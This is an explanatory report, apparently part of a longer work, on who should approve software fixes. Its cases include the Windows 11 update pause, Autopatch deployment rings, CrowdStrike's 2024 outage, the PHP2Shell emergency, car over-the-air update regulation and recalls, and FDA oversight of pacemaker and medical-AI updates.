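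Windows 10 removed that choice in 2015. Ordinary users could then hardly avoid updates without using "radical methods", according to Neowin's *Windows 11 is getting much-needed Windows Update improvements* (2026). The argument for forced updates, as with WannaCry, was essentially that people who don't patch put themselves and others at risk. The argument against them grew stronger in October 2018, when Microsoft withdrew a large Windows 10 update that had deleted some users' files. From 2019, home users could pause updates for up to 35 days, but then had to install any waiting updates before they could pause again.

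In March 2026, Microsoft's *Our commitment to Windows quality* promised to let people pause updates for as long as they needed and restart or shut down without installing them. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft will allow users to indefinitely pause updates in Windows 11* described this as the first change to the mandatory update policy in over a decade.

Microsoft's *Your Windows update experience just got updated* (2026) gave the details in April. It reports two persistent complaints from more than 7,621 user comments: updates came at bad times, and people had too little control over them. The comments came only from people who chose to write in, so they don't show how common the complaints are among all users.

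The two complaints need different remedies, and only one puts security at risk. Microsoft now interrupts people less by holding driver and firmware updates until the monthly security update, so that most PCs restart once a month. Microsoft's *One restart a month for Windows updates* (2026) explains that security updates keep their normal schedule and emergency fixes still install at once, so nobody loses protection. The new menu, in which "Shut down" only shuts down and a separate command installs the update first, hardly reduces protection either. An owner can use it to put off an update for a while, but Windows eventually installs one that has waited too long.

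The new pause, by contrast, has no final limit. Microsoft's *Pause updates in Windows* explains that the owner picks an end date up to 35 days away and can later pick another, as many times as they like. If the owner does nothing, updates resume on the chosen date.

These changes have reached people at different times:

- The renewable pause went to test users in April. It came to ordinary PCs with an optional update in June (Microsoft's *June 23, 2026—KB5095093* (2026)) and then with July's security update, which Endicott (2026), in *Windows 11 finally lets you pause updates forever (with a catch)*, covered. By September it was available on all Windows 11 PCs, according to Windows Latest (2026).
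- The single monthly restart began with updates released from 28 July. In August, Microsoft warned that some devices might not have it yet.
- The plain "Shut down" and "Restart" commands were reaching ordinary PCs in early September. A reviewer at Windows Latest downloaded the August optional update, clicked "Shut down", and the PC simply shut down. Claessens (2026), in *Windows 11 va enfin arrêter de vous imposer ses mises à jour*, also reported that the rollout had begun. Microsoft's notes for that update, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998* (2026), don't mention the change, so it is unclear whether every PC has it.

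### Can a PC now go without patches for good?

Automatic updates on a Windows 11 PC can stay paused if someone renews the pause every five weeks. Before the new pause controls were released, Huculak (2026) objected in *Windows 11 tests new calendar controls to pause automatic updates much longer* that longer delays could leave PCs vulnerable for longer.

WannaCry shows why the old limit mattered. Suppose someone had paused updates for 35 days on 13 March 2017, the day before the patch came out. With a single pause, updates would have resumed on 17 April, 25 days before the attack. If they had renewed the pause once, it would have lasted until 22 May, and the PC would have been unprotected when WannaCry arrived.

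The pause also holds back every update that might need a restart, and Microsoft's description makes no exception for emergency fixes. An owner who pauses updates to avoid a new taskbar therefore also stops the patch for a flaw that attackers are already using. Microsoft's monthly update for November 2026 fixed 1,235 flaws, including one zero-day, meaning a flaw that became known before a fix was available (Nair, 2026, *Windows 11 KB5132061 KB5131087 November 2026 Patch And 1 Zero-Day Vulnerability*). The total overstates the danger to any one household, since attackers use only a small fraction of the flaws that vendors fix, but nobody can tell in advance which ones they will use.

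Microsoft answers that Windows remains secure by default. PCs still update automatically unless the owner intervenes, and the company still recommends installing updates soon after release. It adds that some PCs stay unpatched because of slow connections and failed installations. It has been making updates faster to apply, and Windows now tries to recover from a failed update by itself.

The expiry date is the strongest part of this answer. A person who turned automatic updates off in Windows 7 could forget about it for years. In the study by Wash and colleagues, the three participants who wanted automatic updates but had almost none would have got them back within five weeks if their setting had been a pause. As recommended in earlier sections, standing approvals should expire, and the Windows pause makes a refusal expire too. Silence then counts as consent, which would be a poor rule for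 a repair that an AI agent has just composed but is more reasonable for a security patch that the vendor has tested on many other PCs.

Owners sometimes have a good reason to wait. Microsoft's *September 8, 2026—KB5124008* (2026) lists several faults caused by that day's security update. Some USB audio devices stopped producing sound. The desktop agent Claude Cowork was among the programs that lost access to shared folders, so an AI agent may be unable to repair an update that has disabled it. Most seriously, File History, which backs up personal files, stopped working on some PCs and prompted people to reconnect a drive that was already connected. Microsoft acknowledged this on 19 September and released a correction three days later, so for two weeks some owners lacked the backup that makes other automatic fixes safe.

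A 35-day pause that began on 8 September would have ended on 13 October, the day of the next monthly update, which included the correction. The owner would have avoided the File History fault but gone five weeks without September's security patches. The old rules already allowed a pause of that length. A bad update is therefore a good reason to let owners delay updates for a few weeks, but not indefinitely.

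Unlimited renewal can be justified only by the owner's right to decide, or by changes the owner will never want. Refusing every update may be sensible for some owners, such as those with an old machine that does one job and rarely goes online. Most people would do better to refuse the unwanted change and keep getting security patches, but Windows doesn't make this easy. Each monthly update contains the earlier ones and includes new features alongside the security fixes. Owners who stay on an old version eventually lose the patches too. Microsoft stopped issuing them for the Home and Pro editions of Windows 11 version 24H2 on 13 October 2026, and told owners to move to a newer version.

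Nobody outside Microsoft can yet tell how much the new pause has affected security, because the company's announcements don't include the number of PCs on pause or how often people renew. People tend to keep default settings, and 31 of the 37 laptops in the 2014 study still had the automatic setting, so the number of people who renew for months is probably small. They may well be people who had trouble with an earlier update, and another bad update would give them more reason to renew. WannaCry arrived 59 days after the patch for the flaw it exploited, so the most useful figure would be the share of home PCs that lack a security patch 60 days after its release, compared before and after July 2026.

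## How do organisations approve fixes across thousands of devices?

An employer with 10,000 laptops can't ask 10,000 people about every update, so its administrators decide for all of them through remote management. The administrators set rules in a central service, and each laptop follows them. In Microsoft Intune, a widely used service, a rule might require every laptop in a department to install security patches within two days. Microsoft explains that Intune stores only the rules. A second service, Windows Autopatch, works out which updates the rules allow, and each laptop downloads those updates from Microsoft as a home PC would.

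When one decision covers many devices, asking for approval takes much less time per device. In the printer-driver example, the mother spends a minute on each request, so asking her is better than acting without approval only if she stops more than about 28% of bad fixes. An administrator who spends ten hours checking the same driver for 10,000 laptops spends 0.06 minutes per laptop. With the other figures unchanged, the administrator has to stop only about 9% of bad fixes for asking to be better.

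The delay for each laptop doesn't shrink as the number of laptops grows, because every laptop waits while the administrator works. Suppose attackers are already using the hole that a patch closes, and each hour of waiting leads to half a minute of lost time per device. About nine hours of delay would then outweigh the benefit of even a perfect check.

*Keepers of the Machines* (Li, Rogers and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 102 administrators in the United States and interviewed 17 about how they handle updates. The administrators' work had five stages: learning that an update exists, deciding whether to install it, preparing, deploying it, and dealing with faults afterwards. They had trouble at every stage, including testing updates in good time and recovering from bad ones. Most of the volunteers came from online forums and a professional conference, and the study was qualitative, so it can't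 establish what share of bad updates administrators catch. Nine per cent seems a low threshold, but the claim that they catch more than that is still a guess.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

IT departments have long sorted changes by how much approval they need. The best-known scheme comes from ITIL, a set of practices for running IT services, which the British government began developing in the 1980s.

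| Category | Who approves it, and when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Someone approves the whole class in advance | The monthly security patch |
| Normal | Reviewers assess each change before it goes ahead | A new version of Windows |
| Emergency | A small group decides quickly, and a fuller review may follow | A patch for a hole that attackers are using |

Standard changes are approved in advance. A type of change usually becomes standard after it has gone well several times under review, so a fix that an AI agent has just devised would have to start as a normal change.

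Remote-management products have similar divisions built in. Under the defaults in N-able's *Approval Policy*, the software approves Microsoft's critical and security updates automatically, leaves drivers and feature packs to an administrator, and ignores upgrades. Such defaults sort updates by label, which is only a rough guide to how much damage an update could do.

### Windows Autopatch

Microsoft's *More control for Windows Autopatch updates* (2026) describes controls that the company began rolling out on 1 September and expected to reach every customer by 15 October. Administrators can choose automatic or manual approval separately for monthly security updates, monthly optional previews, and security and non-security updates released outside the monthly schedule. Microsoft recommends automatic approval for security updates and manual approval for optional ones. This makes sense because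 delaying a security patch leaves devices vulnerable, while most changes in an optional preview will arrive the next month anyway.

With automatic approval, the administrator can still delay installation by adding a deferral, which is the number of days Autopatch waits before it offers the update to a device. Manual approval is level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, while automatic approval with a deferral works like level 6, because the update goes ahead unless the administrator stops it in time.

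Organisations usually set different deferrals for different groups of devices, called rings, so that a few devices get each update well before the rest. The table shows the monthly-update settings in a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Windows update policies*. The ring sizes come from Automox, a Microsoft competitor.

| Ring | Share of devices | Days before the offer | Days from offer to deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
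| Test | A handful | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1% | 1 | 2 |
| Fast | 9% | 6 | 2 |
| Broad | 90% | 9 | 5 |

With these settings, the average laptop is offered the update after almost nine days. Employees can schedule the restart before the deadline, according to Microsoft's *Windows quality updates*, but the settings remove the pause button that home users have.

For a critical patch, an administrator can use an "expedite" policy, which overrides the deferrals and acts as an emergency change. Autopatch also uses hotpatching by default, which installs many security patches without a restart. Microsoft says this can get organisations to 90% compliance in half the time. Hotpatching also removes a common reason for delay, because users don't have to stop work.

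An administrator who learns of a fault can pause an update, but the pause only stops new installations. Suppose a company with 10,000 laptops pauses an update on the seventh day. The 9,000 laptops in the Broad ring never receive it, but up to 1,000 others already have it. The administrator must remove it from those laptops separately or wait for a correction. The pause also leaves the 9,000 without any security patches in the same update.

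Microsoft's software can also withhold an update by itself. The *Windows updates API overview* describes "safeguard holds", which stop a device from installing an update that is likely to fail on it. For upgrades to Windows 11, machine-learning software monitors PCs as they upgrade and identifies others at higher risk. A hold is easy to reverse, so there is little reason to ask an administrator first.

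### What a staged rollout can reveal

If a fault hits a share f of devices, the probability that it appears on at least one of n test devices is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A fault that hits one device in 200 (f = 0.5%) has a 39% chance of appearing among 100 test devices and a 99.3% chance among 1,000. In the company with 10,000 laptops, the 100 in the First ring would probably not show the fault, but the 1,000 in the First and Fast rings together almost certainly would. About five of those 1,000 would fail, and pausing the rollout in time would spare about 45 other laptops.

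A company with 1,000 laptops has only 100 in those two rings, so it has a 61% chance of reaching the Broad ring without seeing the fault. Small organisations therefore depend on the vendor, which can watch many customers' devices at once.

The formula assumes that the test devices resemble the rest. If an update breaks an old accounting program that only the finance department uses, testing it on a thousand laptops in other departments won't reveal the problem. Microsoft tries to include varied hardware and software early in a rollout for this reason. Companies often put their IT staff in the first group because they can cope with a broken laptop, but that makes the group less typical.

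Someone must also notice the fault and report it. If only one in five affected employees reports it, f is effectively 0.1%, and the chance of at least one report from 1,000 test devices falls from 99.3% to 63%.

Some faults can come to light too late to keep an update from the Broad ring. Microsoft took 11 days to acknowledge that September's security update had broken File History backups. With the deferrals in the table, Autopatch would have begun offering that update to the Broad ring after nine days.

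A staged rollout also can't repair the devices that fail. That takes a tested way to undo the update, and the people in the early rings need it most. But one test device is enough to reveal a fault that hits every device.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike missed a fault that would have shown up on almost any test computer. Its product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for attacks. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. This part loads early so it can catch malware that starts before other programs.

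CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. It released new versions in stages, and customers could choose the latest version or stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small files, called Rapid Response Content, with rules for recognising suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the choice of version applied only to the sensor. An administrator who kept every computer two versions behind therefore had no such protection against a faulty rules file.

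CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when a new sensor version introduced a type of rule with 21 fields but supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nothing failed at first, because the test rules and the first four real ones accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular match in that field. The sensor then read past the end of its list into invalid memory and crashed Windows.

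CrowdStrike's automatic checker approved the rule because it was also built on the assumption that there were 21 values. The company released the file based on that check, a stress test in March and earlier successful releases. None of those releases had used the 21st field, so they were no evidence that it worked. A good record justifies a standing approval only for changes with the same possible failures as the earlier ones.

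CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but many of the others crashed every time they started, so they couldn't download a correction. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. More than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*; Microsoft estimated 8.5 million. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. By 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99% of its level before the update.

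The company then made several changes:

- The sensor now checks that a value exists before it reads it, and CrowdStrike tests every field with rules that require a specific match.
- Each new rules file goes to a small group of computers first, and then to larger groups after a period of monitoring.
- Customers can choose when and where these files arrive, and can subscribe to notes about them.
- Two outside companies began reviewing the sensor's code.

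The staged rollout is probably the most valuable of these for preventing another outage, because it can catch mistakes nobody has thought of. Customer control is less reliable. A customer who held every file for two hours would have avoided the July 2024 outage, but only because other customers' computers crashed first. If every customer had waited, the same crashes would have happened two hours later. Long delays would also leave customers without new rules for detecting attacks.

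CrowdStrike notes that the file contained configuration data and was neither code nor a kernel driver. But the software that read it ran in the kernel, so the file could do as much damage as a new sensor. An approval threshold should depend on what a change can break, whatever the file type. Because the file's purpose was to gather data on possible new attack techniques, delaying the wider release by an hour to watch a few computers would have done little harm.

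### Computers that can't start

Microsoft announced quick machine recovery later in 2024 as part of a programme to make Windows more resilient. A PC that can't start uses it to fetch a fix from Microsoft:

1. After Windows repeatedly fails to start, the PC opens its recovery environment, a small separate system for repairs.
2. It connects to the internet by cable or password-protected Wi-Fi. An administrator can store the Wi-Fi password in advance.
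3. It searches Windows Update for a fix. In a widespread outage, a Microsoft team studies crash data, then writes and tests one, according to Ameser (2025), in *Get started with quick machine recovery in Windows*.
4. It downloads and applies any fix it finds. If there is none, it shows the user other recovery options or keeps searching. For PCs that keep searching, Microsoft recommends a search every 30 minutes, with a restart after 72 hours.
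5. It restarts. If Windows still won't start, the PC returns to the recovery environment and tries again.

This would probably have helped many of the PCs that CrowdStrike's file had crashed, since the repair consisted of deleting one file.

It is reasonable for the online search to be on by default at home, where nobody may know how to repair a PC that won't start. The PC is already unusable, so a bad fix can do less harm, provided it leaves the owner's files alone. In a company, where the search is off by default, an administrator can check a fix before it reaches thousands of PCs, and may know of unusual software that Microsoft's team hasn't tested.

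Microsoft's default also changes with a PC's status. The search turns off when an employer starts managing a laptop and turns on again when the employer stops. However, a setting that an administrator has chosen explicitly stays in place. A family that buys a former company laptop could therefore find recovery off, with no administrator to turn it on, although a clean installation of Windows would probably solve this.

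This default is weak because administrators may not have time to decide during an outage, when the same few people may be answering calls from every department. *Windows Autopatch* (Cable, 2025) describes a compromise in which PCs managed through Autopatch search for recovery fixes by default but install them only as the administrator's approval settings allow. An early version that Patch My PC tried offered only manual approval. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to approve these fixes automatically, with an optional deferral.

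Automatic approval seems better for most office laptops, because the administrator can decide calmly in advance. Manual approval makes more sense for a PC that runs a factory machine, where a wrong fix could do more harm than a longer wait.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In October 2026, the greater danger was waiting to fix PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but its maintainers didn't fix them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, another team used AI to help develop working attacks. The flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. Better methods of attack had made the repair urgent, so organisations need to reassess known flaws over time.

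The PHP Foundation, which supports the programming language, planned to release patches on 21 October, but someone leaked information about the flaws the day before. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack on 17 October. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement. It saw tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then millions. A company that applied Autopatch's nine-day deferral to its web servers would have left them unpatched until 30 October.

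The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in its alert *Critical security issue affecting PHP*, advised organisations to prepare for immediate updates and to consider taking systems offline if they couldn't fix them at once. On 22 October, 32 British government services were offline, mostly as a precaution while staff installed updates, according to Xinhua's *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat* (2026). Taking a website down interrupts its service but is easy to reverse, so it is a good stopgap.

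Many operators weren't ready to decide whether to approve a fix. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes them spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed. A current list of the software on every machine would have saved them hours, whatever their approval rules were.

On 23 October, PHP warned of a third flaw but left the patch for its next routine release instead of treating it as an emergency. Heaton (2026) explains in *Your website probably runs PHP. Get it patched today* that this flaw affected only sites with an unusual setup, and that PHP recommended changing one setting in the meantime. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP patched seven critical flaws in November, including one that the earlier emergency fix had left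 unresolved. Installing the emergency fix quickly was still sensible, but administrators also needed to install the November patches.

It is hard to tell whether the response was excessive. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls, the devices that filter a network's traffic. But Whittaker concluded in late October that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass hacking, and in December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the profession had overreacted. The shortage of successful attacks doesn't settle the question, because fast patching may have prevented more. The millions of attempts don't settle it either, since one attacker's software can make thousands and most may fail.

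An organisation can patch quickly in an emergency like PHP's and still guard against an outage like CrowdStrike's. A company with 50 web servers can patch one, check that its site still works, and patch the others within the hour. Testing one server reveals any fault that would hit all of them, the kind that causes a mass outage. Finding rarer faults takes hundreds of devices and several days, and the company can skip that search in an emergency. It should have evidence of attacks, or a strong reason to expect them soon, before it treats an update as an emergency. The word "security" on the update isn't enough, as CrowdStrike's customers found.

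### Personal phones in an employer's system

Many employees read company email on their own phones, and some employers require them to enrol those phones in a management system first. The employee still owns the phone, but the employer's administrator gains some power over it. Suppose the father in the family enrols his phone and then can't find it. His employer wants to erase it immediately to protect customers' details. He would rather look for it first, because it has the only copies of his holiday photographs.

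An attack in March 2026 on Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, showed how much harm this power can do. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), citing an unnamed source, reported that the attackers had apparently used Intune's remote-wipe command, which administrators normally use to erase lost or stolen devices. According to a BleepingComputer report reposted by Fixed Intel, the attackers took over an administrator's account and erased nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. Some employees had enrolled their own devices and lost personal data. Stryker told staff to remove its management software and other company apps from their personal devices, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

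Limiting what the administrator can erase is better than requiring the owner's approval for every wipe. Required approval would have protected the employees' photographs, but it would defeat the purpose of the command when a phone is stolen. Android can keep company apps and files in a separate work profile, which the employer can delete without touching the rest of a personal phone. Apple offers a similar type of enrolment for employee-owned devices.

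A system could also let one administrator erase a few devices a day, but delay any further erasures and warn other administrators. The attackers erased more than 400 devices a minute, far faster than any company would need to erase lost phones. Like a staged rollout, the delay would limit the damage from an honest mistake as well as from an attack.

Updates are a milder source of conflict. The employer wants the father's phone to have the latest security patch, and he may want to wait until other people have tried it. The employer can leave that decision to him and still protect its data by blocking company email on any phone that lacks the patch. This division of control is less clear on personal Windows laptops. Microsoft doesn't let employers use Autopatch to choose updates for devices that are only "registered" with them, as personal laptops often are, but it says employers can still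 apply rings to them, which control deferrals, deadlines and restarts.

If an employer blocks email until an employee accepts an update, someone who can't work without email is under pressure to agree, so his consent is only partly free. An employer that needs to control the whole phone should buy him a second one.

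## Who approves a fix when a mistake could injure someone?

A bad fix to a car or a pacemaker can kill someone, and if a car fails, the victim may be a pedestrian who had no say in the fix. Governments therefore don't leave these fixes entirely to vendors and owners. A regulator may have to approve the fix or the vendor's procedures for making fixes. With an implanted device, a doctor helps the patient decide.

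### Over-the-air updates for cars

Carmakers send many updates over the air (by mobile network or Wi-Fi). UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, governs software updates in the countries that apply it. In Great Britain, the regulation became mandatory for new types of car on 1 June 2026, under the timetable in the Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025).

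These countries use type approval, in which a public authority checks that a model meets safety rules before the maker can sell it. An update can change the car after that check. Zastrow (2021), who chaired the carmakers' technical committee, writes that the Regulation aims to keep a vehicle's software compliant with its type approval. Protecting owners' control over their cars was not its main purpose.

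The authority approves the carmaker's procedures for updates and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. During that time, the carmaker can release many updates without asking the authority. It must record whether each update affects an approved system, such as the brakes. If an update takes the car outside its existing approval, the carmaker must get that approval extended or obtain a new one.

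The Regulation also sets conditions for installing an update over the air:

- Before installation, the user must be able to find out what the update is for, which functions it changes, how long it will take and what won't work in the meantime. Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether it succeeded.
- The car must have enough power to finish the update, and to recover if the update fails.
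- If installation could affect safety, the car must be in a condition that makes it safe. If installing while driving may be unsafe, the maker must ensure that nobody can drive the car until the update has finished.
- If an update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a "safe state", a way of operating without unreasonable risk.

Some updates also need skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor. These can go ahead only if someone with that skill is present or controlling the process.

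None of these conditions requires the owner's consent. The Regulation requires only that the "vehicle user" be able to get the information, and it defines users to include drivers, owners, technicians, fleet managers' staff and the carmaker's employees. This broad definition makes sense for an update in a garage, but it doesn't guarantee that the owner hears about the update.

A maker can still choose to ask for the owner's approval. Kia's *Preparing software update*, a page of an owner's manual, shows a screen where the owner chooses "Update Now" or "Cancel Update". The car also checks whether it is safe to update at the time the owner chooses. It must be off and parked, with the parking brake on, the hood closed and the battery sufficiently charged.

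### Who decided what in a Tesla recall

The United States doesn't apply the Regulation. Carmakers there certify their own vehicles, and if a vehicle doesn't meet a federal safety standard, the maker must normally recall it and repair it for free. The regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Tesla's account of a recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026) shows that the owner now has little part in this process.

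On 10 April 2026, Tesla's engineers learned that the rear-view image had appeared late on one of the company's own cars. The car was running software version 2026.8.6, which Tesla had already begun sending to customers. On affected cars, the screen could stay blank for up to 11 seconds if the driver shifted into reverse just after the car powered up. Tesla stopped the release that day and sent out a corrected version the next.

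The company then spent two weeks working out which customers' cars could have the fault. On 27 April, it concluded that the fault broke a federal standard and decided to recall 218,868 cars. By the 21 May filing, more than 99.92% of them had the correction, leaving at most about 175 without it. Tesla planned to send owners recall letters on 3 July, 12 weeks after it began sending the correction.

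Tesla therefore decided to stop the faulty update, release the correction and recall the cars. NHTSA enforces the standard that the cars had violated, but the chronology does not mention the agency approving the correction before Tesla released it. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed* tells owners that they don't need a service visit and don't have to do anything more once the car has the new version, but neither document records whether drivers had to start the installation themselves.

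Acting first was sensible here because, although Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, every day of waiting would have left drivers reversing without a camera. The fix restored an existing function, so few owners would have had a reason to refuse it.

### A camera fix that disabled brakes

On 30 April 2025, Volvo filed a recall of 413,151 cars in the United States because the rear-view camera image might not appear. NHTSA later warned that the over-the-air fix had created a new defect in some hybrid and electric models. If the driver coasted downhill for 1 minute and 40 seconds in a mode that slows the car without the brake pedal, the car could lose all braking.

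NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025) describes a fault in Volvo cars that could make the brakes fail without warning. Volvo received the first report of the symptom on 13 May but didn't reproduce the fault until 11 June. It decided to warn owners the next day and launched a software correction on 16 June. Volvo knew of three related accidents, none of which caused injuries.

The brake defect affected 11,469 cars, and about 1,000 of them still had not been fixed on 15 July. Until their cars were fixed, owners could avoid the fault by turning off the certain driving modes in which it appeared, but those who had missed the recall had probably also missed the advice to do this.

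Owners of affected models who ignored the May camera fix kept working brakes, while those who installed it and then ignored the June correction were in danger. Both updates were safety fixes from the same company, so an owner probably could not have known to refuse the first and install the second. Asking owners to approve each update would have delayed both the harmful one and its remedy. Better tests of how the camera update affected the rest of the car would have been more useful.

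UN Regulation No. 156 requires vehicle makers to have a process for finding such connections between systems. Volvo also sells cars in Europe, where it needs a certificate for its update procedures, so certification evidently doesn't prevent every mistake of this kind.

The camera fix spread slowly. Volvo's figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V282* (2026) show that about 33% of the recalled cars had it by the July 2025 report, 89% by October and 92% by January 2026. In December 2025, Volvo replaced the recall with a new one, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V908* (2025) says that cars repaired under the old recall would also need the new remedy. Some owners needed three updates because of one camera fault, which may make them less willing to accept the next one, as with updates on personal computers.

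### Approving future changes to medical software

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must generally submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for makers of AI software, who may want to retrain it many times as new data arrive. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review a set of changes in advance. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

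Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, described the plan's three parts when an earlier version came out in December 2024:

1. The maker describes the changes it intends to make.
2. It sets out how it will develop, test and introduce them. This includes the data it will use and the results that a new version must achieve.
3. It assesses the expected benefits and risks, including the combined effect of all the changes.

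If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the maker doesn't need a new application for each change the plan covers, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The authorisation doesn't cover changes outside the plan or versions that fail the agreed tests.

For example, suppose an AI system in an intensive care unit warns nurses when a patient's condition becomes unstable. A plan could let the maker retrain the system to give fewer false alarms, provided it detects at least as many real emergencies as before. If the maker wanted the system to predict emergencies 15 minutes ahead, the maker would have to submit a new application, because nurses would be relying on a different function.

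The FDA authorised one device with such a plan, Caption Guidance, in February 2020, before it issued this guidance. The software gives instructions for moving an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart, so that a nurse without specialist training can do the scan. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol for future changes. The protocol must identify the point at which a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and give the test methods and pass marks for the changes it covers.

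The FDA approves a bounded class of changes rather than each change. If the maker retrains the software ten times within the plan, the FDA reviews one plan instead of ten applications. This is a standing approval, like a standard change in an IT department. It has two safeguards that a household's "always allow" button lacks. An expert has examined the limits of the class, and every new version has to pass tests before patients depend on it.

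The FDA must judge the tests before it knows what the later versions will be like, so a test written in 2026 may miss a fault that nobody thought of, as CrowdStrike's automatic checker did. A narrow plan reduces this danger but means the FDA must review more changes.

A plan also doesn't determine who decides to install a change at a particular hospital. Under the guidance, makers should explain whether changes will be automatic or manual, and whether they will be the same on every device. A hospital may reasonably want to choose the date, so that staff don't have to switch to a new version in the middle of a shift.

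### The Abbott pacemaker update

In August 2017, the FDA announced a recall of 465,000 Abbott pacemakers because hackers could have reprogrammed them. The remedy was an update to the firmware, the software built into the device. The update took about three minutes and did not require removing the pacemaker. Fortune (2017) reported that the pacemaker would run in a backup mode during the update, which kept its essential features working.

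The FDA approved the update but didn't tell every patient to have it. Doctors were to discuss the benefits and risks with each patient at the next regular visit and install the update at the clinic if it was appropriate. BioSpace reproduced the malfunction rates from the manufacturer's previous firmware updates. The last column below shows how many cases to expect if all 465,000 pacemakers had the update and the same rates applied.

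| Malfunction | Previous rate | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| The old firmware reloads because the update was incomplete | 0.161% | About 749 |
| The pacemaker loses its settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
| The pacemaker loses diagnostic data | None reported | Unknown |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | About 14 |

Doctors and patients had to weigh these risks against the chance of an attack, which nobody could estimate well. The FDA knew of no patient harmed by such an attack. If a complete failure during the update would be as bad as a successful attack, and we ignore the milder malfunctions, the update is worth having only when the chance of such an attack during the pacemaker's remaining life is above 0.003%, or about one in 33,000.

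Updating a pacemaker in a clinic makes a failure less harmful, which lowers that threshold. Fornell (2017) reports the FDA's advice that patients who depend on their pacemakers should consider having the update somewhere with temporary pacing and a replacement device at hand. Staff were also supposed to save the pacemaker's settings beforehand. These precautions serve the same purpose as a laptop backup, but they require equipment and trained people. If an overnight update at home had failed, a dependent patient would have had no immediate help.

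The FDA told doctors to consider how much the patient depended on the pacemaker, how old the device was, and what the patient preferred. Dependence is a reason both for and against updating, because a patient who needs the pacemaker for every heartbeat is in the most danger from both an attack and a failed update. The device's age is easier to weigh. If a surgeon will replace the pacemaker within a year, the patch has little time to do any good, so declining it may be sensible.

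Asking patients before fixing their pacemakers was worthwhile for reasons that rarely apply to a printer driver. The doctor could judge the medical risk, and the patient could say which danger worried them more. The discussion took little extra time because the patient was coming to the clinic anyway. The main disadvantage was delay, since the next visit could be months away. If hackers had already been attacking pacemakers, the FDA would have had good reason to ask patients to come in sooner.

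Abbott extended the security update to 11 families of implantable defibrillators in April 2018 (Mulero, 2018, *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators*).

Medical supervision doesn't always prevent a bad update. NTD's *FDA Issues Update on Recall of Heart Devices After 4 Deaths Reported* covers a 2026 recall in which Boston Scientific issued software to fix problems caused by one of its earlier updates. Doctors were to see some higher-risk patients promptly, including those who depended on the device and had little battery life left, and see the others at routine follow-up. The company was also preparing a further update for a battery problem. Seeing the most urgent patients first couldn't undo the harm that the faulty update had already caused.

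### What would suit a laptop or a thermostat?

A laptop repair seldom injures anyone. Updating a thermostat is riskier, because a failed update in winter can leave an elderly person in a dangerously cold house. In January 2016, a software fault drained the batteries of some Nest thermostats and left their owners without heating.

| Arrangement | On a laptop | On a thermostat | Who has to be involved |
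|---|---|---|---|
| Check conditions before installing | Wait until the laptop is plugged in and idle | Wait for mild weather | The vendor |
| Recover from failure | Restore the previous version | Keep heating to the last temperature the owner chose | The vendor |
| Explain the change | Say that the scanner won't work for ten minutes | Say that the heating schedule will change | The vendor |
| Approve a class of changes in advance | Let the assistant restore drivers that have passed set tests | Let the vendor correct a sensor reading by up to one degree | The vendor, the owner and preferably an independent reviewer |
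| Decide each case with an expert | Ask a clinician before changing a laptop that controls medical equipment | Ask a carer before changing the heating for someone who is ill | The owner and someone who knows the person at risk |

The arrangements in the first three rows transfer easily because they depend on engineering, and they protect the owner even if nobody reads the notice. The car rules are also a good model for recovery. The device should check that it has enough power to undo the fix as well as to make it. An AI assistant that starts a driver rollback with 4% of the battery left could leave the family with neither version working.

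A change control plan could work for catalogue fixes on a laptop. The vendor would list the types of repair, the tests each must pass and the possible harm, and the mother would give one standing approval. The plan suits composed fixes less well, because they have no earlier test results. An AI agent could first test a composed fix on a copy of the system, but the copy may not include the family's printer.

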